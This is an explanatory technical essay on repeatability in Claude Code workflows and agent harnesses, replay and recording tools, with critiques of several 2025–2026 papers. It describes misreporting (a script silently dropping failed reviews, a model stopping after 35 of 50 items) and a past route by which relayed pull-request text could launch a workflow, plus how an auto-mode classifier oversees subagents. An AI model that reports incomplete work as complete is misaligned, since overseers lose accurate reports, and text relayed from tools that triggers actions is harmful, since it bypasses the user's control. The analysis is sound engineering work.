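| Original run | X fee | Y fee | Y review | X review |
| Relaunch | X fee | Y fee | X review | Y review |

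The third subagent now has a different prompt from the third one in the original run. Under the documented rules, both reviews would run again, even though both had finished and nobody had edited the script.

Anthropic has confirmed that before version 2.1.305, relaunching an unedited script could repeat finished work if its `pipeline()` items or `parallel()` tasks each used several subagents. In that case, completion times could change the order in which subagents started. With only one subagent per item, they would start in list order.

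Anthropic doesn't say what caused the reruns, so the link to completion times is an inference, though a fairly strong one. The fix works only for new runs, perhaps because it changed what the runtime records as subagents start. Anthropic's changelog shows that version 2.1.305 was out by 21 October 2026, so for up to five months users could pay twice for finished work even if they had changed nothing.

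Updating wouldn't help a script that uses completion order. Suppose each review added its findings to a shared list as it finished, and a final subagent summarised the list. The summary's prompt would depend on which review finished first. The array that `pipeline()` returns is safer because each item has its own place in it.

### What the subagents leave behind

The script controls which subagents start and what their prompts contain, but not which files a subagent opens, which commands it runs or what it concludes. These can all vary between two fresh runs.

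The same workflow script can take different paths on different runs, because it can branch on its subagents' answers. For example, Anthropic suggests a workflow that searches for flaky tests until two rounds in a row find nothing new. With the same script and the same tests, one run might take three rounds and the next seven. The essay *Claude Code Dynamic Workflow* therefore overstates how repeatable scripts are when it claims that the same script follows an identical path on every run.

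File changes are harder to handle than varying answers. If a subagent's output stalls for long enough, the runtime restarts it from the same prompt, up to five times. According to Anthropic, the new attempt doesn't get the stalled attempt's transcript, but any files the stalled attempt changed stay changed.

Suppose a prompt asks a subagent to add a ten-dollar late fee to invoice 1042, and the subagent stalls after editing the file. A second subagent given the same prompt finds the fee already on the invoice, has no record of who added it, and may add another ten dollars. A prompt to *set* the late fee to ten dollars would be idempotent and so safer to retry. Claude can also have subagents work in isolated copies of the project, which at least keeps a half-finished edit out of the main files until someone merges it.

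### Reading the plan before it runs

A reviewer can read a workflow's plan before it runs, which isn't possible when Claude decides each step as it goes. With `check-late-fees`, a reviewer can see that every file gets one calculation and one review, that the date comes from `args`, and that no prompt tells a subagent to contact a customer.

Claude Code also writes each run's script to a file, so a user can compare it with an earlier script and see, for example, that a review stage is missing. If the user saves a script as a command, Claude doesn't write a new one for each run. A script in the project's `.claude/workflows/` directory can go through the same review as the rest of the code.

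Whether Claude Code asks for approval first depends on the permission mode:

| Mode | When Claude Code asks before starting a workflow |
|---|---|
| Manual, or accept edits | Every run, unless the user has turned the question off for that workflow in that project |
| Auto | First launch only, or never with ultracode on |
| Bypass permissions | Never |
| Non-interactive (`claude -p` or the Agent SDK) | Never, though permission rules can still block the launch |

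With the Ultracode setting on, Claude plans a workflow for every substantive task. Anthropic recommends auto mode for workflows in its launch announcement. A user who takes that advice approves one script, and later scripts start without an approval prompt, including ones Claude has just written. This is convenient for long jobs, but the user loses much of the benefit of a readable plan.

The manual mode is stricter, because users can turn off the approval prompt only for a workflow they run by name, not for a script that Claude wrote for the current task. However, the approval seems to apply to the name, and Anthropic doesn't mention asking again after an edit. If the approval does carry over, a colleague could change a saved script and the next run would start without a prompt.

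Before version 2.1.210, the word "ultracode" could start a workflow even if it arrived in a pull request comment that another tool had relayed into the conversation. Now the word starts a workflow only if it is in a prompt that the user types.

Even in the strictest mode, reading the script may not show the exact prompt a subagent will receive or the model it will use. The reviewer's prompt in `check-late-fees` includes `${fee}`, which is filled in only after another subagent answers. Since 14 October 2026, according to Anthropic's changelog, an extension can also rewrite a workflow subagent's prompt and change its model.

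The session's permission rules and sandbox determine what a subagent can do. If the rules allow edits, a subagent asked only for a late fee can still edit the contract. In auto mode, a classifier also reviews the subagents' actions. It doesn't treat the script's prompts as requests from the user, so a script can't authorise a risky action just by telling a subagent that the user wants it. A reviewer would have to look in the progress view to find out what a subagent did. During and after the run, this view shows each subagent's prompt, recent tool calls and result.

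### A flawed plan, repeated

*Claude Code Dynamic Workflow* points out that Claude writes the script too, and that a flawed script "will reliably execute a flawed plan". The script above has such a flaw. When a subagent fails inside `pipeline()`, the run continues with `null` in place of its result, and the script's last line removes every `null`. If 3 of 80 reviews fail, the user gets 77 results and no sign that any are missing. Anthropic's own sample script, which audits a web service for missing security checks, ends with the same line.

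This looks a lot like the model's habit of stopping after 35 of 50 items, which the script was supposed to prevent. The difference is that a reviewer can find the cause in one line and correct it for every later run of a saved script:

```javascript
return found.files.map((file, i) => ({
  file,
  review: results[i] ?? 'not reviewed',
}))
```

The essay also argues that a script can't change its strategy when it finds something unexpected, which is partly right. A script can branch on an answer, and Anthropic describes a pattern in which one subagent classifies a task and the script uses the result to choose the next step. But it can only choose among the branches that Claude wrote into it. Suppose the third contract refers to an amendment in another directory. The subagent might mention this in its answer, but the script would still process the other 77 contracts in the same way, and some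 of those fees could be wrong because of similar amendments.

The user can't give the script new instructions during the run. Anthropic advises people who want to approve each stage to make each one its own workflow. It also recommends trying a small part of a large task first, mainly to estimate the cost. Both suggestions would help with the amended contract. A first workflow could read ten contracts and report anything unusual, and Claude could then write the script for the other seventy to account for the amendments.

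## Fixed step order for agents: experiments on run-to-run variation

A Claude Code workflow script fixes which subagents start, but each subagent still chooses its own tools and their order. A developer can fix that order too by putting the model inside an ordinary program, called a harness, that controls which steps and tools the model may use and when. For late fees, the harness could make an agent read the contract, check the due date, calculate the fee and write the report, always in that order. How much this helps depends partly on how much agents vary without it.

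### Agents that choose their own steps

In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave six models 19 office tasks, such as finding a free slot in a calendar or emailing a contact. Each model did each task ten times, producing 1,140 traces (records of the tool calls and final answer in one run). The tools were simulations that always returned the same output for the same input, so any difference between runs came from the model. The temperature was 1.0, the default at most providers.

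To compare the order of tools in two runs, Yagubyan counted the edits needed to turn one list of tool names into the other:

similarity = 1 − (number of edits) / (length of the longer list)

If one run looks up a contact, checks the calendar and creates an event, and another run skips the calendar check, their lists of steps differ by one edit. The longer list has three steps, so the similarity is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. The score for arguments is the share of values that two runs have in common at the same step.

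The average score was 0.87 for tool order and 0.69 for arguments. The final answers matched word for word less than 5% of the time. The argument score was 0.52 for vague requests such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow" and 0.72 for the other tasks. In 60% of cases, the first difference between two runs came in the first two steps, but even the hard tasks averaged only three calls, so there were few later steps where runs could diverge.

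When a model's tool order on a task was consistent (a score of at least 0.90), 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% otherwise. The consistency of tool arguments had no significant link with success, and Yagubyan calls variation in arguments benign. Both findings depend on how Yagubyan scored the runs. A run that left out a required tool counted as wrong, which links tool choice to success by definition. Different search queries may well find the same email, but different payment amounts would not be benign. Forcing an order also wouldn't necessarily raise success, because a difficult task could cause both the errors and the inconsistency.

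### R-LAM's constrained workflow

In *R-LAM*, Sureshkumar (2026) tested a constrained agent on a scientific workflow. The model proposes each action in a fixed format. A separate engine checks the action, runs it and records its inputs, outputs and any error. A researcher can later change one setting and reuse the saved results of every step before the change.

The test workflow had five steps: load a breast cancer dataset, summarise it, standardise the values, train a simple classifier and evaluate it. Sureshkumar ran it as a plain script, with a model choosing actions freely, and with the same model under R-LAM. Each experiment was run 5 to 10 times at temperature zero. All three versions reached an accuracy of 0.9877, and the model chose the same five actions in the same order with and without R-LAM. The experiment therefore couldn't show that R-LAM's constraints made the order more consistent.

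R-LAM scored 1 for replay, which here means returning saved outputs. The unconstrained agent had saved none, so it could only score 0. The plain script also scored 1 and showed no variation between runs. If the researcher already knows the five steps, a script seems simpler, although R-LAM's record of failed actions would still help someone auditing an agent.

### Dhage's harness

*Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (Dhage, 2026) reports a larger experiment with two open-weight models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-3-27B. In the finance task, the agent calculated expected losses on 12 loans, four of which had deliberately invalid data. In the legal task, it classified the ten clauses of a made-up contract by keyword. Both tasks had four steps: load, validate, calculate or classify, and report.

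Without a harness, the agent could call the tools as it liked. The first harness added four constraints:

- The agent moves through a fixed sequence of states, one for each step.
- Each state permits one tool, and the model has to call it.
- The harness checks the type and shape of the tool's output before moving on.
- If a check fails, the harness retries the step a limited number of times and then stops the run.

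A fuller version also required the model to write a plan before the first tool call, listing the states and the tool for each one. If the plan didn't fit the fixed sequence, the harness prompted the model up to two more times by default.

Dhage measured repeatability in two ways. The *reproducibility rate* is the share of runs whose whole trace exactly matches the commonest trace:

*R* = (runs that match the commonest trace) / (all runs)

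The *determinism index* is the average of four similarity scores, for the plan (*P*), the tool path (*T*), the sequence of states (*S*) and the output (*O*):

*D* = (*P* + *T* + *S* + *O*) / 4

Each score is itself an average over every pair of runs, and 100 runs make 4,950 pairs.

The reproducibility rate, *R*, is much stricter than *D*. If 100 runs use the same tools and produce the same report, but 56 of the plans call the first step "load_document" and 44 call it "Load Document", *R* is only 0.56. For the same runs, *D* is 0.875 if the plans are half alike on average. Neither *R* nor *D* measures whether the report is right, so Dhage scored success separately against known answers.

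### The results

Each model did each task 100 times under each condition. The first three columns of figures give the reproducibility rate:

| Task and model | No harness | First harness | Harness with checked plan | Success with checked plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, Qwen | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.980 | 98% |
| Legal, Qwen | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.000 | 100% |
| Finance, Gemma | 0.42 | 0.55 | 1.000 | 100% |
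| Legal, Gemma | 0.56 | 0.38 | 1.000 | 100% |

According to Dhage's significance tests, the first harness helped Gemma on the finance task, made both models less repeatable on the legal task and had no significant effect on Qwen's finance runs. The evidence for this pattern may be weaker than it looks. Dhage gives p-values of 0.006 for Gemma's improvement, 0.038 for Qwen's decline and less than 0.001 for Gemma's decline. A standard comparison of two proportions, using the same counts, gives about 0.07, 0.08 and 0.01 respectively, so only Gemma's decline on the legal task would pass the usual threshold of 0.05.

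Dhage then looked at which parts of the traces differed. In successful runs, the tools, states and outputs were nearly always the same, with or without the harness. The plans varied because the first harness recorded the model's wording without restricting it. The reproducibility rate therefore mostly reflected which phrasing happened to be most common in a batch of 100 runs.

### How much of the gain is real

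The full harness's near-perfect scores are doubtful for the same reason. Once the harness accepts a plan, it logs a standardised list of states and tools instead of the model's own words. Only one list fits a four-step sequence with one tool per step, so every accepted plan looks identical in the log. Dhage acknowledges that this mechanically removes differences in wording from the measured variation.

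The plan couldn't have changed which tools ran either, because each state already permitted only one. A fairer comparison would leave the plan's wording out of the traces in all three conditions. Dhage doesn't report those figures, but the agents without a harness would probably score close to 1 as well, since they succeeded in at least 97% of runs and their successful runs hardly differed. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a fixed order makes an agent's actions more repeatable. Tasks like Yagubyan's vague requests, where models do choose different tools, would be a better test.

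Dhage's abstract also reports 1.000 for all four combinations of task and model, but the table gives 0.980 for Qwen on the finance task. In two of those 100 runs, Qwen didn't call the required tool even after the permitted retries. Even if a harness refuses every other tool, the model may not call the required one.

Even a score of 1.000 leaves some uncertainty. If a fraction *p* of all runs depart from the usual trace, the chance of seeing no departures in 100 independent runs is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when

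*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.0295

The 95% upper bound on the departure rate is therefore about 3%. A firm that ran such an agent 1,000 times a month could not rule out around 30 departures a month. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs with no departures.

The full harness used fewer tokens than no harness at all, but its effect on running time depended on the model:

| Task and model | Tokens, compared with no harness | Tokens, compared with first harness | Time, compared with no harness | Time, compared with first harness |
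|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, Qwen | −14.8% | +2.4% | −14.2% | −12.1% |
| Legal, Qwen | −16.7% | +3.1% | −24.7% | −21.2% |
| Finance, Gemma | −15.9% | +4.7% | +47.0% | +23.6% |
| Legal, Gemma | −16.5% | +3.8% | +41.4% | +14.7% |

Dhage suggests that Gemma needed more attempts to write an acceptable plan, but didn't count the attempts. Extra attempts should also use extra tokens, but Gemma's token use rose only slightly more than Qwen's. Some of the delay may have come from the shared online service that ran the models, which Dhage lists as a limitation.

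### Enforcing rules in code

In *Blueprint First, Model Second* (2025), Qiu, Ye and colleagues at Alibaba take the fixed order further. An expert writes the whole procedure as a program, called the blueprint. The program sets the order of steps and calls the model only for particular jobs, such as interpreting an error log.

The main test was TravelPlanner, a set of trip-planning requests. Some of its requirements are explicit, such as a budget, and others are common sense, such as not sending the traveller to the same restaurant twice. With Claude Sonnet 4, the blueprint system met every requirement in 35.56% of trips. ATLAS, a multi-agent system from Google, did so in 18.00%.

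Under the blueprint, for example, the program removes restaurants already used in the itinerary before the model picks the next one, so the model cannot repeat a restaurant. ReAct, an agent that decides each step as it goes, made this mistake 156 times.

Qiu and colleagues tested whether the blueprint won because it contained rules the other systems had never received. They added the same rules to the other systems' prompts and compared all the systems on 100 tasks. The blueprint scored 37.20, and the best of the others, again ATLAS, scored 24.50. This suggests that enforcing a rule in code works better than stating it in a prompt.

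The size of that advantage is uncertain, however, because several of the reported figures don't fit together:

- The score in the 100-task comparison is supposed to be the average of two shares, for common-sense and explicit requirements met. In the main test those shares were 92.71% and 49.76%, which average about 71, not 37.
- The blueprint reportedly broke common-sense rules only 11 times in 1,000 trips, but 45.56% of its plans failed at least one such rule. That would mean at least 455 violations.
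- The table gives results for 1,000 tasks, but the blueprint's pass rates are exact multiples of 1/180, and the benchmark's smaller validation set has 180 tasks. The systems may not all have faced the same requests.

The blueprint also broke more explicit requirements than ATLAS (336 versus 265). Qiu and colleagues explain that they focused on the common-sense rules and could add checks for the explicit ones.

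Alibaba's experience with production servers is easier to interpret. To diagnose a Java program that has run out of memory, an engineer copies its memory, which briefly freezes the program, so the server should first stop receiving customers' requests. About six times a quarter, someone or something copied the memory of a server still in use. Qiu and colleagues changed the blueprint so that it couldn't continue until the server was out of service, and the number fell to zero. This wasn't a controlled experiment, but the check directly blocks the dangerous action. The order of steps didn't make the model's diagnosis equally reliable. Engineers accepted about 60% of the draft reports unchanged and another 30% after a minor edit.

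### Inside a fixed step

A harness for late fees could stop an agent from skipping the due date or sending a bill before calculating the fee, but only if it controls every tool that could perform those actions. If the agent also has a shell, it could do several steps in one command, and the harness would record a single call.

A fixed order doesn't determine the code that an agent writes inside a step. Suppose the "calculate" step asks for a Python function, and two runs produce these:

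```python
# First run
def late_fee(amount, days):
    return amount * 0.02 if days > 0 else 0

# Second run
def late_fee(amount, days):
    return amount * 0.02 * (days // 30)
```

For a $100 invoice that is 75 days late, the first function returns $2 and the second returns $4. Both runs followed the same four steps, and both results are numbers, so a check on the output's type would accept either. If the contract charges 2% for each full or partial 30-day period, the correct fee is $6 and both functions are wrong.

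Even at temperature zero, the model could write different functions on different runs. Saving one of them and reusing it would make the fee repeatable but wouldn't ensure that it was correct.

A measure from Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, makes the difference between consistency and success explicit. They score the consistency of an agent's outcomes on a task as

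*C* = (2*p* − 1)²

where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0. A firm would obviously prefer that last agent to one that never succeeds, so the consistency score is useful only alongside the success rate.

### When to leave the order free

A developer can fix the step order only if somebody knows the right steps in advance. When an agent investigates an unfamiliar problem, the result of one step often determines what is worth trying next.

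*Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science* (2026) compares a fixed sequence of prompts with agents on research code that no longer reproduces its results, using the same model, Qwen3-Coder, for both. On the simplest errors, the success rate was 28.6 percentage points higher with the agent OpenCode than with the prompt sequence, and 43.4 points higher with Claude Code. The agents' freedom to choose their steps was probably not the only reason, because they also interacted with the code differently.

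Fixed stages can work well for repairs too. According to the survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a system called Agentless repaired software bugs more effectively than agents that planned their own steps. It always located the fault, wrote a repair and then validated it. These stages are broad enough to suit most bugs, unlike a fixed list of files to inspect.

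Zhang, Chen and Feng (2026), in *Behavioral Controllability of Agentic Models for Information Extraction*, describe how a fixed sequence can miss information. Their workflow summarises part of a research paper and then extracts the names of the datasets it used. If a dataset appears only in an appendix outside that summary, the workflow can't go back to find it. This is a reasonable argument for free order, but their experiment doesn't test it well because they ran each system only once and had not completed a run of the version that chooses its own tools as it goes.

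Even advocates of fixed order accept that it doesn't suit every task. Qiu and colleagues recommend general-purpose agents for open-ended problems. In their tests on simulated science experiments, the blueprint and the free agent both failed at tasks such as plant growth, which required discoveries that nobody could have written into a procedure beforehand. Rabanser and colleagues note that a consistent sequence of actions helps auditors but may be less desirable in open-ended creative work, where they suggest leaving sequence consistency out of the consistency score.

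### Limiting where variation can spread

A developer can also fix certain points in a process and leave the agent free between them. *MarkovSim* (2026) describes an agent for engineering simulations that works this way. Within each state, the model can reason and call tools in any order, but when it carries out a plan, each step has to pass a check before the next one begins.

Mandl and colleagues propose a general version of this idea, which they call a *controlled variation space*. It begins with an approved state, such as a particular version of the code and its requirements. The agent can then work in any order, but its result doesn't become the new approved state until it passes an exit check. The developer sets the check's conditions before the run and prevents the agent from changing them.

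In their example, an agent adds a check for invalid bank account numbers (IBANs) to a payment service. There are seven conditions, including that the existing tests pass, that the agent adds no unapproved packages and that it leaves the acceptance tests unchanged. They imagine three runs:

| Run | What the agent does | Exit check |
|---|---|---|
| First | Writes the validation itself | Accepts it |
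| Second | Uses an unapproved package | Rejects it, even if the code works |
| Third | Writes different code with the same tested behaviour | Accepts it |

The first and third results are equivalent in the sense defined in the first section. However, if the requirements don't specify whether account numbers may contain lowercase letters, one accepted version might allow them and the other might not.

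The position of the check depends on what the agent can affect before reaching it. An agent editing an isolated copy of the code can work freely, because the developer can discard the result. A payment or a sent email is hard to take back, so the check has to come first. Mandl and colleagues combine this with how easily someone can verify the result:

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
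| Reversible | Let the agent work freely and accept results automatically | Accept results, with sampling or later review |
| Irreversible | Apply a strict check before the action | Require human approval, or don't use a model at this point |

Mandl and colleagues say they haven't tested their conceptual proposal and that an accepted result may still be wrong. They cite Dhage's experiment as evidence that checking plans removes the remaining variation, but don't discuss the change in what the harness logged.

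For late fees, the proposal would let an agent read the contract and its amendments in any order. Before a bill went out, a program could easily check that the fee was a positive number and that the clause the agent quoted appeared in the contract. Checking whether the agent had interpreted the clause correctly is much harder, and the firm can't unsend a bill, so a person would have to approve the bill first.

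## Recording external calls: DFAH, Chronicle and AgentRR

Even if an agent takes the same steps every time, its result can change because a web service or a model replies differently. Developers can remove this variation by saving each reply and replaying it later. rr does this for system calls, and a workflow's journal does it so that a run can continue after a crash. Newer systems save whole replies from models, tools and web services so that developers can test changed code against an old run or reuse a successful run on new tasks.

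The main difficulty is that a changed program may send different requests from those in the original run, so the saved replies may not apply.

### An old answer to a new question

Suppose a firm bills a customer 100 euros and needs the amount in dollars. The script requests the rate for Monday 30 March from a currency service, gets 1.08 dollars per euro and prints $108. A developer records the reply. The contract requires the rate on the due date, Tuesday, so an agent corrects the script to request the rate for 31 March. Tuesday's rate was 1.10 and the right bill is $110, but the recording contains only Monday's reply.

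What happens next depends on the replay tool's rule for unmatched calls:

| Rule | Rate the script gets | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Serve the next saved reply from that service | 1.08 | Prints $108 without an error |
| Require the same request, otherwise stop | None | The replay fails and reports the new request |
| Require the same request, otherwise call the live service | 1.10 | Prints $110, but the test now depends on the network |

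Serving the next reply is the most dangerous rule, because the corrected script appears to give the same wrong bill as before. Calling the live service is harmless for a currency lookup, but if the unmatched call were a payment, the test would charge a real card. Stopping is probably the best default.

*Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) describes agrepl, a tool that records an agent's network traffic. During replay, agrepl matches each call to a recorded one using a key computed from the request. It blocks all outbound traffic, so an unmatched call can't reach the real service. Mudasiru reports perfect fidelity in 250 replays across five workloads. Fidelity here means reproducing the recorded run, so this result doesn't show how well the tool works after someone edits the agent.

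The system in *The Log is the Agent* (2026) identifies a tool reply by the tool's name and a hash of its arguments. It identifies a model reply by a hash of the entire request, including the instructions and tool definitions, so changing even one word of the prompt prevents a match.

A key like this can't distinguish two identical requests. If a script checks whether a payment has gone through and gets "pending", then checks again and gets "paid", the replay must return those responses in the same order. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) describes a replay system that puts each request into a standard form, then checks both the call's position and its content. The standard form prevents false mismatches but can hide real ones. If a developer strips dates from requests because timestamps keep causing mismatches, requests that differ only in their dates become identical.

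### Live reruns and controlled replays

*NovaFabric* (2026) points out that people use "replay" to mean two things. In a live rerun, the agent gets the same input and the model generates new replies, which tests whether the agent would make the same decision again. In a controlled replay, saved replies take the model's place, which tests the ordinary code around the model.

As with a workflow's journal, the code between calls has to be deterministic but the model doesn't. According to *Repair or Resample?*, the recording must also include every reply, outside input and scheduling decision that affects the run.

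*Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) presents the Determinism-Faithfulness Assurance Harness (DFAH), designed for banks that may have to show a regulator how an agent reached a decision. Its three tasks are assessing suspicious transactions, checking proposed trades against investment limits and dealing with faulty financial data. For each case, DFAH runs the agent live several times and compares its tool calls and decisions with those of the first run.

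A difference in results is evidence about the model only if nothing else has changed. The developer has to fix the case, the prompt, the model version, the sampling settings, the tools and the data behind them. It is also worth checking what the harness actually sent. Khatchadourian (2026) found in a follow-up, *DFAH-Bench*, that some older requests to Claude had omitted the temperature setting even though the log recorded it as zero.

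Simulated data also has to return to its starting state before each run. For example, DFAH's `apply_fix` tool corrects a faulty record. If the first run changes the record and nobody restores it, the agent finds nothing wrong in the second run and may reasonably make a different decision, which the harness would count as inconsistency.

Mixing saved and live calls can cause the opposite problem. A saved reply might show that the fix worked, but replaying it doesn't change the simulated database. If the agent then looks up the record live, it finds the original fault. Calls that write and read the same data should therefore either all come from the recording or all run live.

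### What DFAH measured

In the experiments with tools, Khatchadourian ran each model eight times on ten cases. A case counted as repeatable only if all eight runs agreed:

| Task and model | Same decision | Same tools, same order | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactions, Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 40% |
| Transactions, gpt-oss-20b | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Transactions, Claude Opus 4.5 | 90% | 100% | 70% |
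| Transactions, Claude Sonnet 4 | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| Trades, Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 30% |
| Faulty data, Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| Faulty data, Claude Sonnet 4 | 40% | 40% | 80% |

Each case is worth ten percentage points, so these figures are rough. Still, Qwen got six of the ten transactions wrong and repeated each mistake eight times. In the full set of 50 transactions, the right decision is to dismiss half of the alerts, so an agent that dismissed everything would be perfectly repeatable and 50% correct.

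Khatchadourian argues that accuracy figures aren't trustworthy for compliance until a model is highly repeatable, and that an auditor may prefer Qwen because its errors are at least consistent. A consistent error is easier to reproduce and explain. But a bank can estimate a varying agent's accuracy by running it more often, and a consistent error could affect every similar customer. The paper itself warns that a consistent wrong answer may be worse if it escapes review.

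The paper also suggests that smaller models are more repeatable. In separate experiments without tools, the best group, with 7 to 20 billion parameters, scored 100%, and gpt-oss-120b scored 9.7%. However, Khatchadourian grouped the models by how repeatable they had been, so the 100% is largely a result of the grouping. Granite 3 8B was in the best group when run locally but in a lower group when run by a cloud service, which suggests that how a model is served matters as well as its size. The paper projected its results for stress tests, such as restarting the agent or corrupting a tenth of the tool replies, rather than measuring them.

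### Repeating a decision without support for it

DFAH has a separate measure for whether an agent's explanation matches the evidence it retrieved:

support = (claims that match retrieved evidence) / (all claims)

Suppose an agent escalates a transaction because "the customer is high-risk and the account is two weeks old". If the customer record shows a high risk rating and a six-year-old account, support is 0.5. The agent could give this explanation in all eight runs and score 100% for repeatability.

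The harness checks whether a claim matches by comparing words, names and numbers, and its results agreed with a person's on 89% of a sample of 100. Khatchadourian found a moderate correlation (0.45) between support and repeatability, but only in the experiments without tools, and differences between the tasks might explain it. The results for tool-using agents don't include support. A fully supported decision can still be wrong, since an agent could quote the risk rating accurately and then wrongly dismiss the alert.

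In July 2026, Khatchadourian tested two newer models, running each three times on 100 cases. After excluding cases with invalid records, the average agreement was:

| Model | Decision | Tools and order | Tools, arguments and results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 95.1% | 69.4% | 51.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94.2% | 66.9% | 45.0% |

In one case, Sonnet called the same four tools in the same order in all three runs and escalated each time. But in one run it worded its search for earlier fixes differently and found nothing, while the searches in the other two runs found a record of 50 similar cases.

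These figures suggest that if a developer combined a live model with saved tool replies, the model would often make unmatched calls, whose arguments aren't in the recording. Khatchadourian avoided this by using simulated tools that compute a reply to any request. But a simulated search that returns nothing whenever the wording is unfamiliar still has unmatched calls, and the agent may treat the empty result as evidence.

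*DFAH-Bench* also compares two models acting as gates, which decide whether a banking agent has enough evidence to act. On cases with known rules, one gate repeated its verdict 98.7% of the time but was right only 54.5% of the time. The other repeated its verdict 93.1% of the time and was right 82.6% of the time. When evidence was missing, the more consistent gate still approved a third of the requests. However, it approved no forbidden actions, while the other gate approved two.

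The recording may also be incomplete. Khatchadourian deleted the first tool call from the records of 48 runs, and the agreement scores stayed perfect because every record had lost the same call. Comparing the records with a separate log of completed calls exposed every deletion.

### Cut-point replay in Chronicle

*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) uses controlled replay to turn a past failure into a regression test, which checks that an old bug hasn't come back. In one example, a customer asks to sell about $1,000 of shares. The model treats the dollar amount as the number of shares and orders the sale of 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000.

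The test works like this:

1. The developer marks each function that calls the model, calls a tool or chooses the next step. Chronicle calls these functions boundaries.
2. During the original run, Chronicle saves the input and output of each call, along with details such as the model version. It labels the calls `agent[1]`, `place_order[1]` and `agent[2]`.
3. After the failure, the developer adds a limit on the value of an order to `place_order` and writes a check that the tool refuses this one.
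4. In the test, Chronicle serves `agent[1]` from the recording, so the same mistaken order reaches the tool.
5. `place_order[1]` and `agent[2]` run live, with the new code.
6. The test passes if the tool refuses the order and fails if the sale goes through.

If an agent later deletes the limit while tidying the code, the test fails again. Chronicle can also serve every call from the recording, but such a test runs only the code between the calls, so it would never execute the new limit.

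The developer chooses which calls run live, and calls after the first live one can still come from the recording. A live `place_order` must use a test account, because otherwise a failed test would sell real shares. Running the second model call live would normally bring back variation and cost money, so the developer could serve that call from the recording too.

Chronicle matches saved replies by the function's name and how many times the program has called it. It stops if the program makes more or fewer calls than before. Chawla and Koul acknowledge that this check misses a change in call order if the number of calls to each function stays the same. The check they describe doesn't compare arguments either, so a replayed currency lookup would return Monday's rate when the program requests Tuesday's. The developer would have to run that lookup live.

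### How well the tests catch faults

Chawla and Koul tried Chronicle on six incidents, including an oversized refund, a payment in the wrong currency and the deletion of a production file. Each agent had three steps and a simulated model. In all six cases, the tests failed on the faulty code and passed on both the repaired code and a harmless edit. Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, repairs and checks together, so they treat this as evidence that the mechanism works, not as a general detection rate. Replaying every call also gave the same result in 20 repetitions, as expected with a simulated model.

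They then made 192 small changes to the repaired tools, such as replacing `>` with `>=`, to see how many the tests would notice:

| Result | Changes |
|---|---|
| Caught by the test | 51 |
| No effect on the check's result for the recorded input | 110 |
| Affected only details that the check ignores | 31 |

None of the missed changes let the recorded unsafe action through. But each recording tests only one input, so a test with a $190,000 order can show that the limit exists without showing whether it takes effect at the right amount.

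A comparison test that served every call from the recording caught none of the changes, but it is a very weak baseline because it never runs the code that changed. An ordinary unit test that passed the recorded arguments to the tool would probably catch the same 51 changes. Cut-point replay might have a bigger advantage in agents with loops and repeated attempts, but the benchmark has no such agents.

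### Secrets in a recording

A recording copies prompts and tool arguments, so it can contain passwords, customers' names and account numbers. Chronicle removes sensitive values before it saves anything. The timing matters because the team commits the recording to its repository along with the test. Everyone with access can then read it, and deleting the file later leaves a copy in the repository's history.

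Removing a value can change how the replay behaves. If Chronicle replaces an account number with a placeholder, a tool that checks the number's format might reject a payment it originally accepted. An invented number in the same format would avoid this, as long as the same one replaces the original everywhere. Chawla and Koul say their method preserves the structure that tests rely on, but they don't report how many secrets it finds.

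### Recorded actions for new tasks

AgentRR and the LOOP Skill Engine use recordings to do new work, so they deliberately change what they replay.

*Get Experience from Practice* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proposes AgentRR for repetitive tasks such as filling in web forms and booking hotels. AgentRR records a person or an agent doing the task, then summarises one or more recordings as an "experience" that can guide later runs. A low-level experience is a list of exact actions, such as typing a date into a particular box, with variables in place of the original values. It is fast but depends on the page keeping the same layout. A high-level experience is a plan in ordinary language, from which a model works out the actions for the current page. AgentRR uses the low-level experience unless the page or task has changed too much, in which case it uses the plan.

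A check function limits what the agent may do during replay. In the paper's web-form example, it stops the agent from filling in the date after the gate because no valid recording did so. This could prevent a mistake if the form depends on the order of the fields, but it could also block a harmless variation that nobody recorded.

The form is the only case study. Feng and colleagues say OpenAI's computer-using agent spent about three minutes on it without finishing. They say AgentRR filled it in quickly, but don't give its time or success rate. They acknowledge that changing page elements and pop-ups make fully reliable replay difficult.

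Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Good to Go*, describe LOOP, which handles tasks that run on a schedule. In their example, an agent gets the current time, looks up the weather in Beijing and adds a line to a log. LOOP records the first run and replaces the parts that will change:

```
Recorded line:  2026-03-30 09:00 Beijing, sunny, 25C
Saved template: {{current_time}} {{step_2_result}}
```

It replaces the longest matching text first, so the whole weather report becomes one variable before a shorter match such as "Beijing" can break it up. Later runs repeat the recorded actions without using a model, call the weather service live and put the new values into the template.

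LOOP could therefore fetch a new currency rate every day, unlike a replay that serves saved replies. But the algorithm Wang and colleagues describe looks for variables only in text the agent writes to files. If the agent had typed Monday's date into the lookup command, LOOP might keep fetching Monday's rate and record it under each new date.

### Where LOOP's 99% comes from

The title of Wang and colleagues' paper claims 99% success, but the paper gives no success rate for any of its experiments. In the experiment that comes closest, they replayed one recorded task 100 times, and each replay called the same tools in the same order. Replaying a list of actions without branches would always give that result, even if the log were wrong.

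The paper does contain a formula for success. If *p* is the chance that the first run is correct, the chance that all *K* runs are correct is

*P* = *p* × 1^(*K* − 1) = *p*

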